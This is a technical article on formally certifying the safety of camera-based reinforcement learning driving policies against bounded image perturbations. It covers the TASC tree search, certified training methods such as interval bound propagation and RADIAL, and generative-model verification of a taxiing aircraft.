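Light haze that mixes 20 per cent white into an image raises a black pixel by 51 grey levels, while Wu and colleagues train their policies for changes of at most three levels. Glare can turn part of an image completely white. A sticker that changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each produces a change with a Euclidean length of 5, while the example certificates that Chiang and colleagues show for object detectors cover a length of 0.36.

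Camera movement causes a similar difficulty. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, so a pixel budget large enough to include it would be too loose to be useful. If a sharp edge between black and white moves by one pixel, the pixels along it change by the full range of brightness. A per-pixel budget of half that range (0.5) already lets the adversary turn any image into uniform grey. The policy then receives the same image whether the road is clear or blocked, so no method could certify "keep" for one and "brake" for the other.

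A box over the pixels, which gives each pixel its own range of brightness, can represent a camera movement only if the movement is very small. One test set in the verification competition illustrates this. Its creators set each pixel's range to the lowest and highest brightness that occur while an indoor camera moves. According to Ladner and colleagues, the camera moves by, for instance, a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. The best verifiers proved 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples in six, but these results don't show that the same networks tolerate larger movements, such as those from a loose camera mount. Estornell and colleagues instead describe the possible images through a few physical quantities, such as the angle of an object, so they don't need a separate range for every pixel.

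The procedure starts from a particular image and covers small changes to it. An image of a new road that looks nothing like the recordings is not a disturbed version of any of them, and a larger ε does not usefully change that.

### What verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN won the verification competition in 2021, 2025 and 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an addition that discards parts of the input region as soon as the verifier has ruled out violations there. On one set of control problems, it reduced the size of the problem and the total running time by more than half.

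Verifiers can now settle many questions about networks that take small images. One 2026 test set used two networks, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, that sort 32-by-32-pixel images into 100 classes. α,β-CROWN settled 80 per cent of the 200 questions, with 100 seconds for each, even though the set excluded images that simple linear bounds could already certify.

Obtaining these guarantees still lowers accuracy considerably. Ladner and colleagues report results for a convolutional network trained to be easy to certify, on a task with ten classes. At a budget of 2/255, it classified 85 per cent of undisturbed images correctly and was provably correct under disturbance on 60 per cent. The verifier ran out of time on another 14 per cent, after 1,000 seconds per image. For a network of the same design trained for a budget of 8/255, accuracy on undisturbed images was 58 per cent and provable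 accuracy was 35 per cent. A certificate for a driving policy may need bounds for hundreds of images, so 1,000 seconds per image soon becomes impractical.

Newer architectures appear in the competition only in reduced form. Its vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60 per cent of undisturbed images correctly. Its version of the YOLO object detector takes 52-by-52-pixel images and has a much smaller core than the original. The largest image classifier has 138 million parameters, but in some of the questions about it only one pixel can change. Median smoothing can handle a full-size detector, but its guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

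A verifier's code can contain bugs, so it may produce a false certificate even when its method is sound. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 questions. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result or missing counterexample for it and 94 for the fourth-placed tool. Two researchers built the runner-up in two months, largely by having an AI system write the code. It settled 3,108 questions and is not listed among the tools with errors. In the long term, the organisers want to require every verifier to output a proof with its verdict.

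## Checking every future those actions allow

Knowing which actions an adversary can cause in one image is not enough to determine where those actions lead. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call a check of one decision "step-wise" and a check of a whole run "multi-step". Step-wise tools are more mature, and only three methods in their table are multi-step. Wu and colleagues extend a step-wise check to a whole run by simulating every action the adversary could cause, then every action it could cause in the resulting states, and so on up to the horizon.

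### The adversarial safety certification problem

The car starts in a known state s₀. At each step t the adversary adds a disturbance δ(t), no larger than ε, to the image, and the car moves to

s(t+1) = τ(s(t), π(f(s(t)) + δ(t))).

The adversarial safety certification problem is to find the largest ε, written ε*, at which no choice of δ(0), …, δ(T−1) brings any of the states s(0), …, s(T) into the unsafe set U. The adversary can use its full budget at every step. It may know the policy and the true state, and it may plan ahead, for example by causing a harmless action now that makes a harmful one possible later.

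Searching over disturbances directly is impractical, because the braking car's images have 9,216 pixels and the adversary would have 138,240 numbers to choose over a run of 15 steps. But a disturbance affects the car only through the policy's action. If two disturbances cause the same action in the same state, the next state is also the same, so it is enough to search over sequences of actions. With five actions and 15 steps, there are still about 30 billion sequences, though an adversary with a small budget usually can't cause most of them.

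### Growing the tree

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, TASC, returns a lower bound on ε*. It builds a tree in which each node holds a true state and the image that belongs to it:

1. Start at s₀ with a budget of zero and follow the policy for T steps. This gives a single chain of states. If one of them is unsafe, there is nothing to certify.
2. Raise ε to the next value on a fixed schedule.
3. At every node before step T, compute the set of actions that the adversary can cause. For each action in the set that has no branch yet, simulate it and add the resulting state and its image to the tree.
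4. Treat the new nodes in the same way until every branch reaches step T.
5. If a new state is unsafe, stop and return the previous budget. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

A larger budget permits every disturbance that a smaller one does, so the algorithm only has to add to the tree it already has. Starting with small budgets and increasing them also reduces computation, because small budgets give small trees and the algorithm doesn't have to complete the tree for a budget once it finds a collision.

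For example, a car starts 24 metres behind a stopped vehicle, moving at 10 metres per second, and must stay at least one metre away. Once a second, it chooses to coast or brake. In each second the gap shrinks by the current speed, and braking then lowers the speed by 5 metres per second. The horizon is three steps, and the schedule is 0, 1/255, 2/255, 3/255.

| Budget | New possible action | States added (gap, speed) | Result |
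|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (24, 10), (14, 5), (9, 0), (9, 0) | safe |
| 1/255 | none | none | safe |
| 2/255 | coast at (14, 5) | (9, 5), (4, 0) | safe |
| 3/255 | coast at (24, 10) | (14, 10), (4, 5), (−1, 0) | collision |

Without a disturbance, the car brakes at once and stops 9 metres from the other vehicle. A budget of one grey level changes nothing, because "brake" is the only possible action at every node. With two grey levels, the adversary may be able to make the car coast in the second step. TASC simulates this, finds that "brake" is the only possible action in the new state, and follows the car until it stops 4 metres away. With three grey levels, the adversary may be able to make the car coast in the first step. The car is then 14 metres from the other vehicle, still at its full speed of 10, and hits it despite braking in both remaining steps. TASC therefore returns 2/255. It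 has visited 9 states, while the full tree for two actions and three steps has 15.

The tree also catches errors that occur without an adversary. If the perception model overestimates the gap so much that the undisturbed car enters the unsafe set within the horizon, the first chain already contains the violation. The calculation doesn't use the perception model's accuracy, because the simulator moves the car from its true state, not the predicted one.

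### Why the answer is never too high

Soundness requires that no adversary with the returned budget can bring the car into U within the horizon. The proof is by induction over time steps. The car starts at the root of the tree. Suppose that its true state at step t is a node. However the adversary changes the image within the budget, the policy takes an action from the computed set, and the tree has a branch for every action in that set. The algorithm has simulated this branch, so the car's next state is also a node. Every state the car can reach within the horizon is therefore in the tree, and the algorithm has checked that none of them is in U.

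Each step of the argument relies on an assumption. The action set must contain everything the adversary can cause. The node must hold the image the camera would really produce, and the simulator must give the state that would really follow. The car must start exactly at s₀, and the test for whether a state is unsafe must be correct.

If the action depends on more than the latest image, each node has to store more. A policy that receives the last four frames is manageable, because the node can store all four and the verifier can allow each to change by ε. A policy with an internal memory, such as a recurrent network, is much harder to handle. Two disturbances can cause the same action but leave the memory in different states, so one node would have to represent many memory states. Marzari and colleagues list this as an open problem. The usual bounding methods include memory states that no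 real history could produce, which causes false alarms or very cautious certificates.

### How far too low it can be

Suppose the search fails at 3/255, so TASC returns 2/255. If the adversary can cause every action in the computed sets, it can follow the branch to the collision by choosing a suitable disturbance at each node, because each time step has its own budget. The true limit ε* is then below 3/255, and the returned value is too low by less than one step of the schedule. Under this assumption, TASC is complete up to the spacing of the schedule. If the camera and the adversary can both produce only whole grey levels, a schedule of whole grey levels loses no precision, since no disturbance lies between two and three levels.

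The assumption rarely holds exactly, as the four-pixel example showed. If no disturbance of 3/255 can cause "coast" at (24, 10) in the worked tree, the car might withstand 10/255, far more than the returned 2/255. The returned budget can also be well below ε* if every budget on the schedule passes, because the algorithm then returns the last one and ε* can be anywhere above it.

With median smoothing, the designers also have to divide the permitted error probability among the nodes. With 500 nodes and an overall limit of 5 per cent, each node may contribute only 0.01 per cent. Rechecking the nodes at the next budget with fresh noise uses up more of the permitted error probability.

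### How much of the tree the search visits

In 2022, Wu and colleagues measured TASC's efficiency on their highway simulations, capping the tree at 500 nodes. The search explored less than 5 per cent of the full tree at a horizon of 5 steps, less than 0.01 per cent at 10 steps, and less than 0.001 per cent at 15.

The two smaller fractions are less impressive than they look. Related highway experiments in an earlier paper allow five actions: change to the left or right lane, speed up, slow down, or do nothing. If the car in Wu and colleagues' version has the same five, the full tree for ten steps has about 12 million nodes, and 500 nodes are about 0.00004 of it. For 15 steps the fraction is about 0.00000001. Any search that stops after 500 nodes would produce fractions this small. Only the five-step result has to come from the policy itself, because 500 nodes would be about 13 per cent of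 that tree.

The 500-node cap allows an average of about 3.2 actions per node over 5 steps, 1.7 over 10 steps, and just under 1.4 over 15. A search can therefore certify a budget over 15 steps only if the adversary cannot change the policy's action in most of the states the car can reach. This is plausible for a policy trained to resist disturbances and much less so for an ordinary one. When a search hits the cap, the only sound answer is the last budget whose tree it finished, and the completeness argument no longer applies.

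Each node is also slow to check, because the verifier has to recompute the networks' bounds for its image at every budget. If that takes ten seconds per node, a tree of 500 nodes takes about 83 minutes per budget for one starting state.

TASC is hard to compare with other multi-step methods. Marzari and colleagues report that these methods have no standard benchmarks, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling motion, uncertainty and requirements over time. They also call scalability the dominant bottleneck.

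### An earlier search for the lowest reward

A similar tree search appears in an earlier paper that Vorobeychik also co-wrote, *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021). (The first author is Fan Wu, not the Junlin Wu of the safety certificates.) *CROP* certifies a lower limit on the total reward of a disturbed policy. One of its algorithms, CROP-LoRE, grows a tree of possible runs in a deterministic environment and takes the lowest total reward among them.

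It does not use a fixed schedule. The policy adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to its input many times and averages the resulting action values. If q₁ is the highest average and q₂, q₃ and so on are the next ones, all rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action ranked k + 1 is impossible as long as the Euclidean length of the disturbance is below

r(k) = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q(k+1))),

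where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.1 and values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, the second action becomes possible at a budget of about 0.014 and the third at about 0.052. The algorithm puts these thresholds in a queue and always goes on to the smallest, so it examines only budgets at which something can change. α,β-CROWN gives no such threshold. It bounds the network for one given budget at a time, and a fixed schedule suits it better.

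A reward search can also drop a branch early if no reward is negative and the branch has already collected as much as the worst complete run, because the branch can't lower the minimum. A safety search can't drop branches this way, because a run that has been safe for 14 steps can still end in a collision at step 15. But the safety search can stop as soon as it finds one unsafe state.

Fan Wu and colleagues give some evidence that such searches can be tight. When they attacked the certified policies, the rewards that remained equalled the certified limits over a wide range of budgets. The certificates varied a great deal between tasks. They were strong on the video game Freeway but non-trivial only for small budgets on Pong. Wu and colleagues say the algorithm's main limitation is its running time, which is exponential in the worst case, and they consider the algorithm unsuitable for large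 action sets or long horizons. For their own highway task they certified 10 steps, although an episode can last 30.

Their confidence calculation deserves some caution. The experiments set the probability that the limits hold at each attackable state to 0.95. For a tree with N such states, they put the confidence in the whole certificate at 0.95 to the power N, which is about 60 per cent for ten states and 8 per cent for fifty. They argue that N is typically small because real attackers can disturb only a few steps, but the adversary in their own problem statement disturbs every step.

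A certified minimum reward does not in general show that the car is safe. Suppose a car earns up to one point per step for 30 steps and a crash ends the episode. A car that crashes in step 29 can still have 28 points, so a certified minimum of 25 does not rule out a crash. Designers could instead define a reward that is −1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, so that a certified total of 0 would be a safety certificate. They would need the true state to compute that reward, as TASC does. More recently, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) bounds a utility that accounts for risk as well as the average total reward. Moderately risk-averse training generally raised the certified bounds, but too much risk aversion could lower them again.

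### One start and a few steps

A TASC certificate covers one policy and one starting state. If the car starts at a gap of 24.1 metres instead of 24, every later image is slightly different and the certificate does not apply. Designers can repeat the search from many random starting states and use the share that passes to estimate how often a random start can be certified. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) instead aims for a guarantee over the whole space of initial states.

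A certificate can hold even when a collision beyond its horizon is already unavoidable. Suppose the car in the worked tree coasted once more at (9, 5) instead of braking. It would end the third step 4 metres from the other vehicle, travelling at 5 metres per second. That state counts as safe, so the three-step certificate would still hold, but the car would crash one second later whatever it did.

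In the earlier example of the misjudged gap, the car that brakes right after its mistake first comes closer than one metre at step 18, so a 15-step search would not find the violation even with a budget of zero. The horizon must be at least as long as the car takes to stop, or the final states must pass a stricter test, such as leaving enough room to brake.

The duration of 15 steps depends on how often the policy acts. At ten decisions a second, they last 1.5 seconds. The documentation for highway-env, the family of simulators used in the highway experiments, includes a configuration with two decisions a second (Farama Foundation). At that rate, 15 steps would last 7.5 seconds.

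### What the simulator has to provide

The search needs a simulator that can both simulate transitions and render the image for every state in the tree, though Wu and colleagues mention only the first requirement. The action set at a node depends on the image there, and they assume that designers do not know the function f that turns states into images, so the simulator has to supply them. In their experiments, highway-env can do this because it can return a grey-scale picture of the scene along with the positions of the vehicles.

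For a real car, recordings contain images only from the runs that took place, which is a serious obstacle to checking every future. If the car braked at 24 metres on the test track, no image shows what the camera would have recorded had it coasted. Designers could stage the coasting run too, but they would have to do the same for every branch, with the same light and background.

The search also has to return to earlier states and try other actions. Fan Wu and colleagues note that their algorithm needs no formula for the transitions, only an environment that supports this back-tracking. A simulator does so by saving and restoring its internal state, which usually contains more than the few variables used to define safety. For example, the positions of the two nearest vehicles do not determine what happens next if a third is about to change lanes. The search therefore needs fuller access to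 the true state than training does, since a log of positions beside each image is enough for training.

### When the next state is random or the actions are continuous

Guo, Lee and colleagues object in *RAVE* that existing verification techniques need a known transition function and a deterministic policy, neither of which real environments may offer. TASC depends on determinism because it simulates each action once. If an action leads to a collision one time in ten, a single simulation misses it nine times out of ten, and the induction fails at that node.

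If an action has only a few possible outcomes, the tree can have a branch for each. For example, if the driver in front may or may not brake, every action has two successors, and 15 steps multiply the number of branches by up to 32,768. The certificate then covers the driver's worst behavior as well as the worst disturbance, and it may fail even at a budget of zero. Fixing the simulator's random seed makes the run deterministic, but the certificate then holds only for that sequence of random events. If outcomes vary continuously, as with a gust of wind, no finite list of branches is complete, so designers have to compute with sets of states or settle for a bound on the probability of a violation.

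Continuous actions cause the same difficulty. If a disturbance can move the brake command anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, infinitely many next states are possible. Simulating the two ends and a few points between them doesn't prove that the rest are safe, because the policy may react differently to an image from the middle of the range. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) computes guaranteed limits on the outputs of a robot's policy under bounded observation errors, but these limits cover only one decision. To cover a run, designers must track a whole range of states from step to step and bound all the images those states could produce. The tree doesn't need these bounds because each node has exactly one image. Methods that track ranges, such as that of Estornell and colleagues, compute an outer approximation of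 the reachable states, which can include states the system can't reach. This excess tends to grow with the horizon.

### When the simulator differs from the road

A small error in the rendered images reduces the disturbance that a certificate covers. If no pixel of a rendered image differs from the camera's by more than η, then a camera image that an adversary has changed by up to ε − η is still within ε of the rendered one. A certificate for ε therefore protects against disturbances of up to ε − η. A certificate for three grey levels gives no guarantee unless the rendered image matches the camera's to within three levels at every pixel, and a slightly misplaced edge or shadow causes a larger error than that.

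The disturbance budget does not cover errors in the simulated motion. Suppose the real brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second each second instead of 5. On the branch that passed at 2/255, the car is then 7 metres from the other vehicle after braking and coasting, still moving at 7 metres per second, and reaches it one second later. Without a disturbance, the car with the weaker brakes still stops 2 metres away, so an ordinary test drive might not reveal that the certificate is false. Requiring a larger safety distance in simulation can compensate for such errors, provided the designers can bound how far the real car deviates from the simulated one over the whole horizon. Once the real car deviates, its camera also produces images that belong to no node, and the action sets have to cover those as well.

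Other methods share this weakness with TASC. Marzari and colleagues observe that most verification methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, whereas deployed systems face disturbances, changing conditions and imperfect models. They leave open whether a guarantee should apply to the policy alone, to the policy in one environment, or to a set of environments.

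## Training policies so that larger disturbances can be certified

Even with an exact simulator, the budget that TASC returns depends on the policy, and a policy that drives well may get a budget close to zero. Ordinary training adjusts the networks only on images the camera produced and doesn't limit how they respond to slightly different images.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, which are always equally bright in real pictures, and a brightness of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of 12 metres. Consider two perception models:

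Network A: gap = 100·x₁ − 80·x₂

Network B: gap = 10·x₁ + 10·x₂

On real pictures, A and B both predict 20 times the shared brightness, so their squared errors give no reason to prefer either. But an adversary who can change each pixel by one grey level can move A's prediction by 0.71 metres and B's by only 0.08. If the car coasts whenever the predicted gap is at least 12.5 metres, the adversary can make it coast by changing pixels by one grey level with A, but needs more than six with B.

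### Good scores without a certificate

Video games provide clear examples of this. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the training method RADIAL and compared it with two standard algorithms, deep Q-learning (DQN) and A3C. The table gives average scores on two Atari games, and the last two columns allow disturbances of up to 1/255 per pixel.

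| Game | Training | No disturbance | Under attack | Greedy worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0 |
| BankHeist | A3C | 1,109 | 1,102.5 | 0.5 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,344.5 |
| Pong | DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 |
| Pong | A3C | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 |

The attack is projected gradient descent, which adjusts the pixels over several steps to change the policy's action. For the last column, Oikarinen and colleagues find every action the bounds allow at each time step and have the policy take the one to which it assigns the lowest value.

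The A3C policy on Pong wins every point under attack but loses every point in the greedy worst case. Either a better attack would defeat it, or the bounds are too loose to show how robust it is. We can't tell which from the scores, but in either case a designer has no proof that the policy is robust.

The greedy score is not a certificate, because it follows only one path and another might be worse. In a small test on the game Freeway, it matched an exhaustive search at three budgets, but at two others it was too high in 3 of 40 episodes. Such errors are tolerable in a benchmark score but not in a safety proof, because the missed path could be the one that leads to a collision.

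### What training should maximise

A large certified budget is easy to get if reward does not matter. A car that ignores its camera and always brakes behind the stopped vehicle is safe under any disturbance of the image, and it never gets anywhere. Wu and colleagues therefore combine two aims: nominal reward, which is the reward without an adversary, and the certified budget. With a weight λ for the second aim, the objective can take the form

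maximise R(π) + λ · ε*(π).

Gradient-based training cannot use this objective directly. TASC estimates ε* by searching a tree at a few fixed budgets, so a small change to a network's weights usually leaves the estimate unchanged and occasionally changes it abruptly. The search is also far too slow to repeat at every training step. The training methods instead use losses that are quick to compute and should make a larger certificate likely. Running TASC after training is still necessary to check whether they succeed.

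### Interval bounds through two layers

Most of these losses need limits on a network's output for every image within the budget. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, compute them by storing each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. For a layer with weights W and constants b,

new centre = W·μ + b, new radius = |W|·r,

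where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is then applied to the lower and upper limits separately.

Take a third perception model, Network C, with two layers:

p = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), q = ReLU(2x₂ − x₁)

gap = 10·p + 10·q

Both pixels are 0.6, and each can change by 0.02, or about five grey levels. In the first layer, p has centre 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 and radius (2 + 1) · 0.02 = 0.06, so it lies between 0.54 and 0.66. The same holds for q. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. In the second layer, the predicted gap has centre 10 · 0.6 + 10 · 0.6 = 12 and radius 10 · 0.06 + 10 · 0.06 = 1.2, so it lies between 10.8 and 13.2 metres.

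For these images, however, p + q equals x₁ + x₂, so Network C computes the same function as Network B. Its true range is 11.6 to 12.4. Interval bounds give exactly this range for Network B and prove that the car brakes, but for Network C they don't rule out coasting.

So a policy can lack a certificate because it is sensitive, like Network A, or because its weights make the bounds loose, like Network C, and training can fix both problems. If the loss includes the interval bounds, gradient descent moves the weights towards values that make those bounds tight. Gowal and colleagues found that training with interval bounds adapts the weights to these loose bounds surprisingly well, and works better than training with bounds that are tighter but slower to compute. Computing the intervals takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

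Gowal and colleagues found that they had to start training with a budget of zero and raise it slowly to the target. They also put all the weight on ordinary accuracy at first and later shifted part of it to the bounds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their best network reduced the verified error rate at a budget of 8/255 from the previous best of 78 per cent to 68 per cent, so about two thirds of the test images still had no proof of a correct answer.

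They checked the finished networks with an exact solver instead of intervals, because training with one kind of bound can produce networks that only that kind of bound can verify. Wu and colleagues likewise use α,β-CROWN for the final check. Its linear bounds would handle Network C easily, since the substitution preserves the dependence between p and q. Training with intervals can therefore penalise a network that would have passed the final check, and so reduce reward unnecessarily.

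### Four training methods

Wu and colleagues compare four methods. All of them train a PSRL policy.

**Standard adversarial training** runs an attack during training and fits the Q-values on the disturbed image:

(y − Q(g(o + δ), a))²

Here y is the usual Q-learning target and δ is the disturbance that the attack found. This method needs no bounds, but it prepares the policy only for disturbances the attack can find. Gowal and colleagues describe a digit classifier that withstood 200 steps of projected gradient descent from ten random starts, but an exhaustive search found a disturbance within the same size limit that made it classify an "eight" as a "two".

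*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) treats this method, which uses one fixed budget throughout training, as the simplest case of a wider family. Other members raise the budget in stages, so that each stage starts from a policy that already withstands smaller disturbances, or skip any budget that the current policy already withstands.

**RADIAL** uses interval bounds on the Q-values. Its loss is

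L = κ · L_nominal + (1 − κ) · L_adv,

where L_nominal is the ordinary Q-learning loss and κ sets the balance. For the action a that the policy took and each alternative b, L_adv adds the product of two numbers:

D = max(0, Q(a) − Q(b))

overlap = max(0, H(b) − L(a) + D/2)

As before, H(b) is the upper limit on the value of b, and L(a) is the lower limit on the value of a. The term D/2 requires a margin between the two intervals.

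In the four-pixel example of the previous sections, keeping speed is worth 0.5 and braking 0.2, so D is 0.3 and the margin is 0.15. At a budget of 0.05, the upper limit for braking is 0.25 and the lower limit for keeping speed is 0.4. The overlap is 0.25 − 0.4 + 0.15 = 0, so the penalty is also 0. At a budget of 0.15, the limits are 0.35 and 0.2. The overlap is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.09, even though the adversary cannot make this car brake. Gowal and colleagues avoid this kind of false alarm in classifiers by merging the last layer with the comparison between outputs, which bounds the difference directly.

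Multiplying by D concentrates the training on states where a wrong action loses a lot of value. In the earlier misjudged-gap example, coasting and braking differ in value by 1 at 14 metres and by 95 at 12 metres, so each unit of overlap counts 95 times as much at 12 metres. But D comes from the Q-network's estimates, so if the network has not learned that coasting is dangerous, RADIAL will not train the policy to avoid it.

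**PSRL-AT** uses the state labels. It computes interval bounds on the predicted state and penalises the error of both limits as well as that of the prediction. With a weight c, the perception loss has the form

‖g(o) − s‖² + c · (‖g_low − s‖² + ‖g_high − s‖²).

For a single coordinate whose interval has midpoint m and radius r, the part in brackets equals 2(m − s)² + 2r², so it grows with the midpoint's error and the interval's width. Networks B and C both predict the true gap of 12 metres exactly, but the penalty is 0.32 for B and 2.88 for C.

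Unlike RADIAL, this penalty does not depend on the action. It penalises an interval of a given width as much at 60 metres, where the car coasts regardless, as at 12 metres. PSRL-AT may therefore sacrifice accuracy near the unsafe set to gain robustness where it isn't needed.

**PSRL-Hybrid** first updates both networks end to end and then updates g again with the supervised loss. The second update is needed because an end-to-end loss does not require g's output to match the true state. If g's output were twice the true length of every gap and the Q-network halved it, the car would behave the same way and RADIAL's loss would not change. The supervised update moves g's output back towards the true gap in metres. The two updates can conflict, since the weights that best separate the action values may not be the ones that best predict the state.

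### The driving experiments

Wu and colleagues tested the methods on three highway-env tasks: Highway, with one-way traffic; Twoway, with oncoming traffic; and Exit, where the car has to reach an exit. The state that g predicts consists of the positions of the two nearest vehicles. Wu and colleagues assume that the car knows its own position and, in Exit, its distance to the exit, so g does not have to extract these from the image. They also assume that the adversary cannot alter these values, so the certificates do not cover, for instance, a false satellite position.

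Wu and colleagues trained policies with each method for 40,000 steps, using target budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255. They then compared the nominal reward, the budget certified by TASC, and the error of the predicted state.

Adversarial training had the largest effect. Combined with PSRL, it improved certified safety while keeping nominal reward high and state predictions accurate. RADIAL and PSRL-AT each did best in some comparisons and badly in others, so neither is a reliable default.

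Some of this unevenness is to be expected, because robust training lowers the undisturbed score more on some tasks than on others. Oikarinen and colleagues trained PPO with and without RADIAL on games whose levels are generated by a program. In Fruitbot, RADIAL lowered the undisturbed score on the training levels by 7%, from 30.2 to 28.0. On new levels under an attack of 5/255, it scored 25.8, compared with 8.5 for ordinary PPO. In Jumper, RADIAL lowered the undisturbed score on the training levels by 24%, from 8.7 to 6.6.

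The certified budget is also an imperfect measure of how safe a policy is. TASC stops at 500 nodes, so a policy whose action rarely changes gets a larger certificate than one whose action often changes between harmless alternatives, even if neither can crash. In the games, too, greater stability did not always mean better play. On Freeway, the older robust method SA-DQN provably kept its action in every frame at 1/255, slightly more often than RADIAL-DQN, but scored 30 points to RADIAL-DQN's 33.

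### How much do the state labels help?

The baselines in these experiments have the same architecture as the new methods. All four methods predict the state from an image and give the Q-network only that prediction. The experiments therefore mainly test whether it helps to keep using the true-state labels during adversarial training. They do not compare policies that use the true state with policies that do not, and they provide little evidence about whether a policy that first predicts the state is easier to certify than an ordinary network from pixels to actions.

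One could test that by training an ordinary network of similar size with RADIAL and running TASC on it, since TASC needs the true state from the simulator but does not need the policy to predict it. If the ordinary network's certificates were equally large at the same reward, the labels would still be useful for finding faults, but not for robustness.

Comparing the methods by state error is also slightly unfair, because PSRL-AT and PSRL-Hybrid train explicitly to reduce it, while RADIAL has no term for it. Accurate state predictions make faults easier to find and may help on images the tree never visited, but they are not evidence of certified safety because a certificate does not depend on state error.

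A better argument for the labels is that they could make robust training easier, though the driving experiments do not test this directly. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the shortage of robust training methods for reinforcement learning partly to two difficulties that classification does not have. It is hard to tell which action caused a reward, and the training data change as the policy changes. Predicting the state from a fixed set of labelled images avoids both difficulties, provided the set covers the states that the final policy visits. Designers can train the state predictor g much as they would train a robust classifier, with a numerical target in place of a class, and use reinforcement learning only for the small Q-network.

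### Later work on certified training

Interval bounds are still at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, notes that interval bounds are more general than linear relaxations, and that until very recently both worked with only a few network designs. Advances in certified training can help with the perception model even if they are developed without reinforcement learning in mind.

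*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains Q-learning policies that add random noise to their input. Designers usually find the certified size of disturbance for such policies by a numerical search, which provides no useful gradient for training. CAMP converts that size into a differentiable quantity and trains the policy to increase it. CAMP was developed because the return that existing methods can certify falls rapidly to zero as the permitted disturbance grows, a trade-off much like the one in the driving tasks. However, CAMP certifies the policy's expected return rather than its safety.

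*DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) applies interval bounds to the Q-values of an agent that protects radio communication from jamming. The agent's input is a list of state variables, each uncertain by a fixed amount, so the bounds start from a box with few dimensions, as they do for the Q-network in PSRL.

None of these methods makes a policy robust in general, and training for a pixel budget can make a policy more vulnerable to other changes. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) changed the brightness, contrast and rotation of game images and added compression artefacts. Policies with ordinary training withstood these changes better than those trained with RADIAL or a method related to SA-DQN. Oikarinen and colleagues had named contrast and brightness as more realistic threats to self-driving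 cars and left them to future work. They also decline to call RADIAL a "certified defence", because the training gives no certificate for images it has not covered.

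## Verifying the policy with a learned model of the camera

TASC certifies one starting state at a time, because each node of its tree holds one image. A car that may start anywhere between 20 and 25 metres from an obstacle, in morning or evening light, could receive any of infinitely many images at its first step. To cover them all, a verifier needs a description of the whole set. Designers can get one by using the image-state pairs from PSRL to train a network that produces the images a camera could show in a given state.

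Such an image generator, G(s, z), takes the state s and a short list of latent variables z, which stand for everything else that changes the picture, such as the light or the surface of the road. Joined to the policy π, it forms a single network that maps a few numbers to an action. The equations of motion τ, which designers often know, then give the next state:

s(t+1) = τ(s(t), π(G(s(t), z(t)))).

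The image is now only an intermediate layer. A verifier can start from a box over s and z, with perhaps a dozen dimensions instead of thousands, and compute a set that contains every possible next state. Repeating this up to the horizon gives an enclosure of the reachable set, the set of all states the system can enter. If the enclosure contains no unsafe state, the policy is safe from every start in the box, whatever values z takes along the way. The method also applies to end-to-end networks, because the policy doesn't have to predict the state.

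### An aircraft on a runway

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) proposed this method and tested it on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second. A camera on the wing supplies greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels. A network predicts the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to −0.74·p − 0.44·θ.

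Katz and colleagues trained their generator as part of a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), using 10,000 labelled images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A second network, the discriminator, receives an image and a state and estimates the probability that the image is real, while the generator learns to produce images that get a high estimate. They gave the generator two latent variables, mainly to represent the position along the runway, which determines how much of a centreline dash is visible.

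Most verifiers required a simpler kind of network, so the researchers trained a small one to copy the generator's images. They also tried training the small network directly against the discriminator, but it produced only images from between the dashes, a common fault called mode collapse. Because the discriminator scores images one at a time, a generator can score well while leaving out much of what the camera records. This is a serious problem for verification because the proof then leaves out the same images, with no indication that they are missing.

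The verification method divides the states into a 128 by 128 grid of cells. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all values of z. The equations of motion turn these limits into a box of next states, and every cell that the box touches counts as a possible successor. A cell is safe if no chain of successors leads off the runway. The analysis showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

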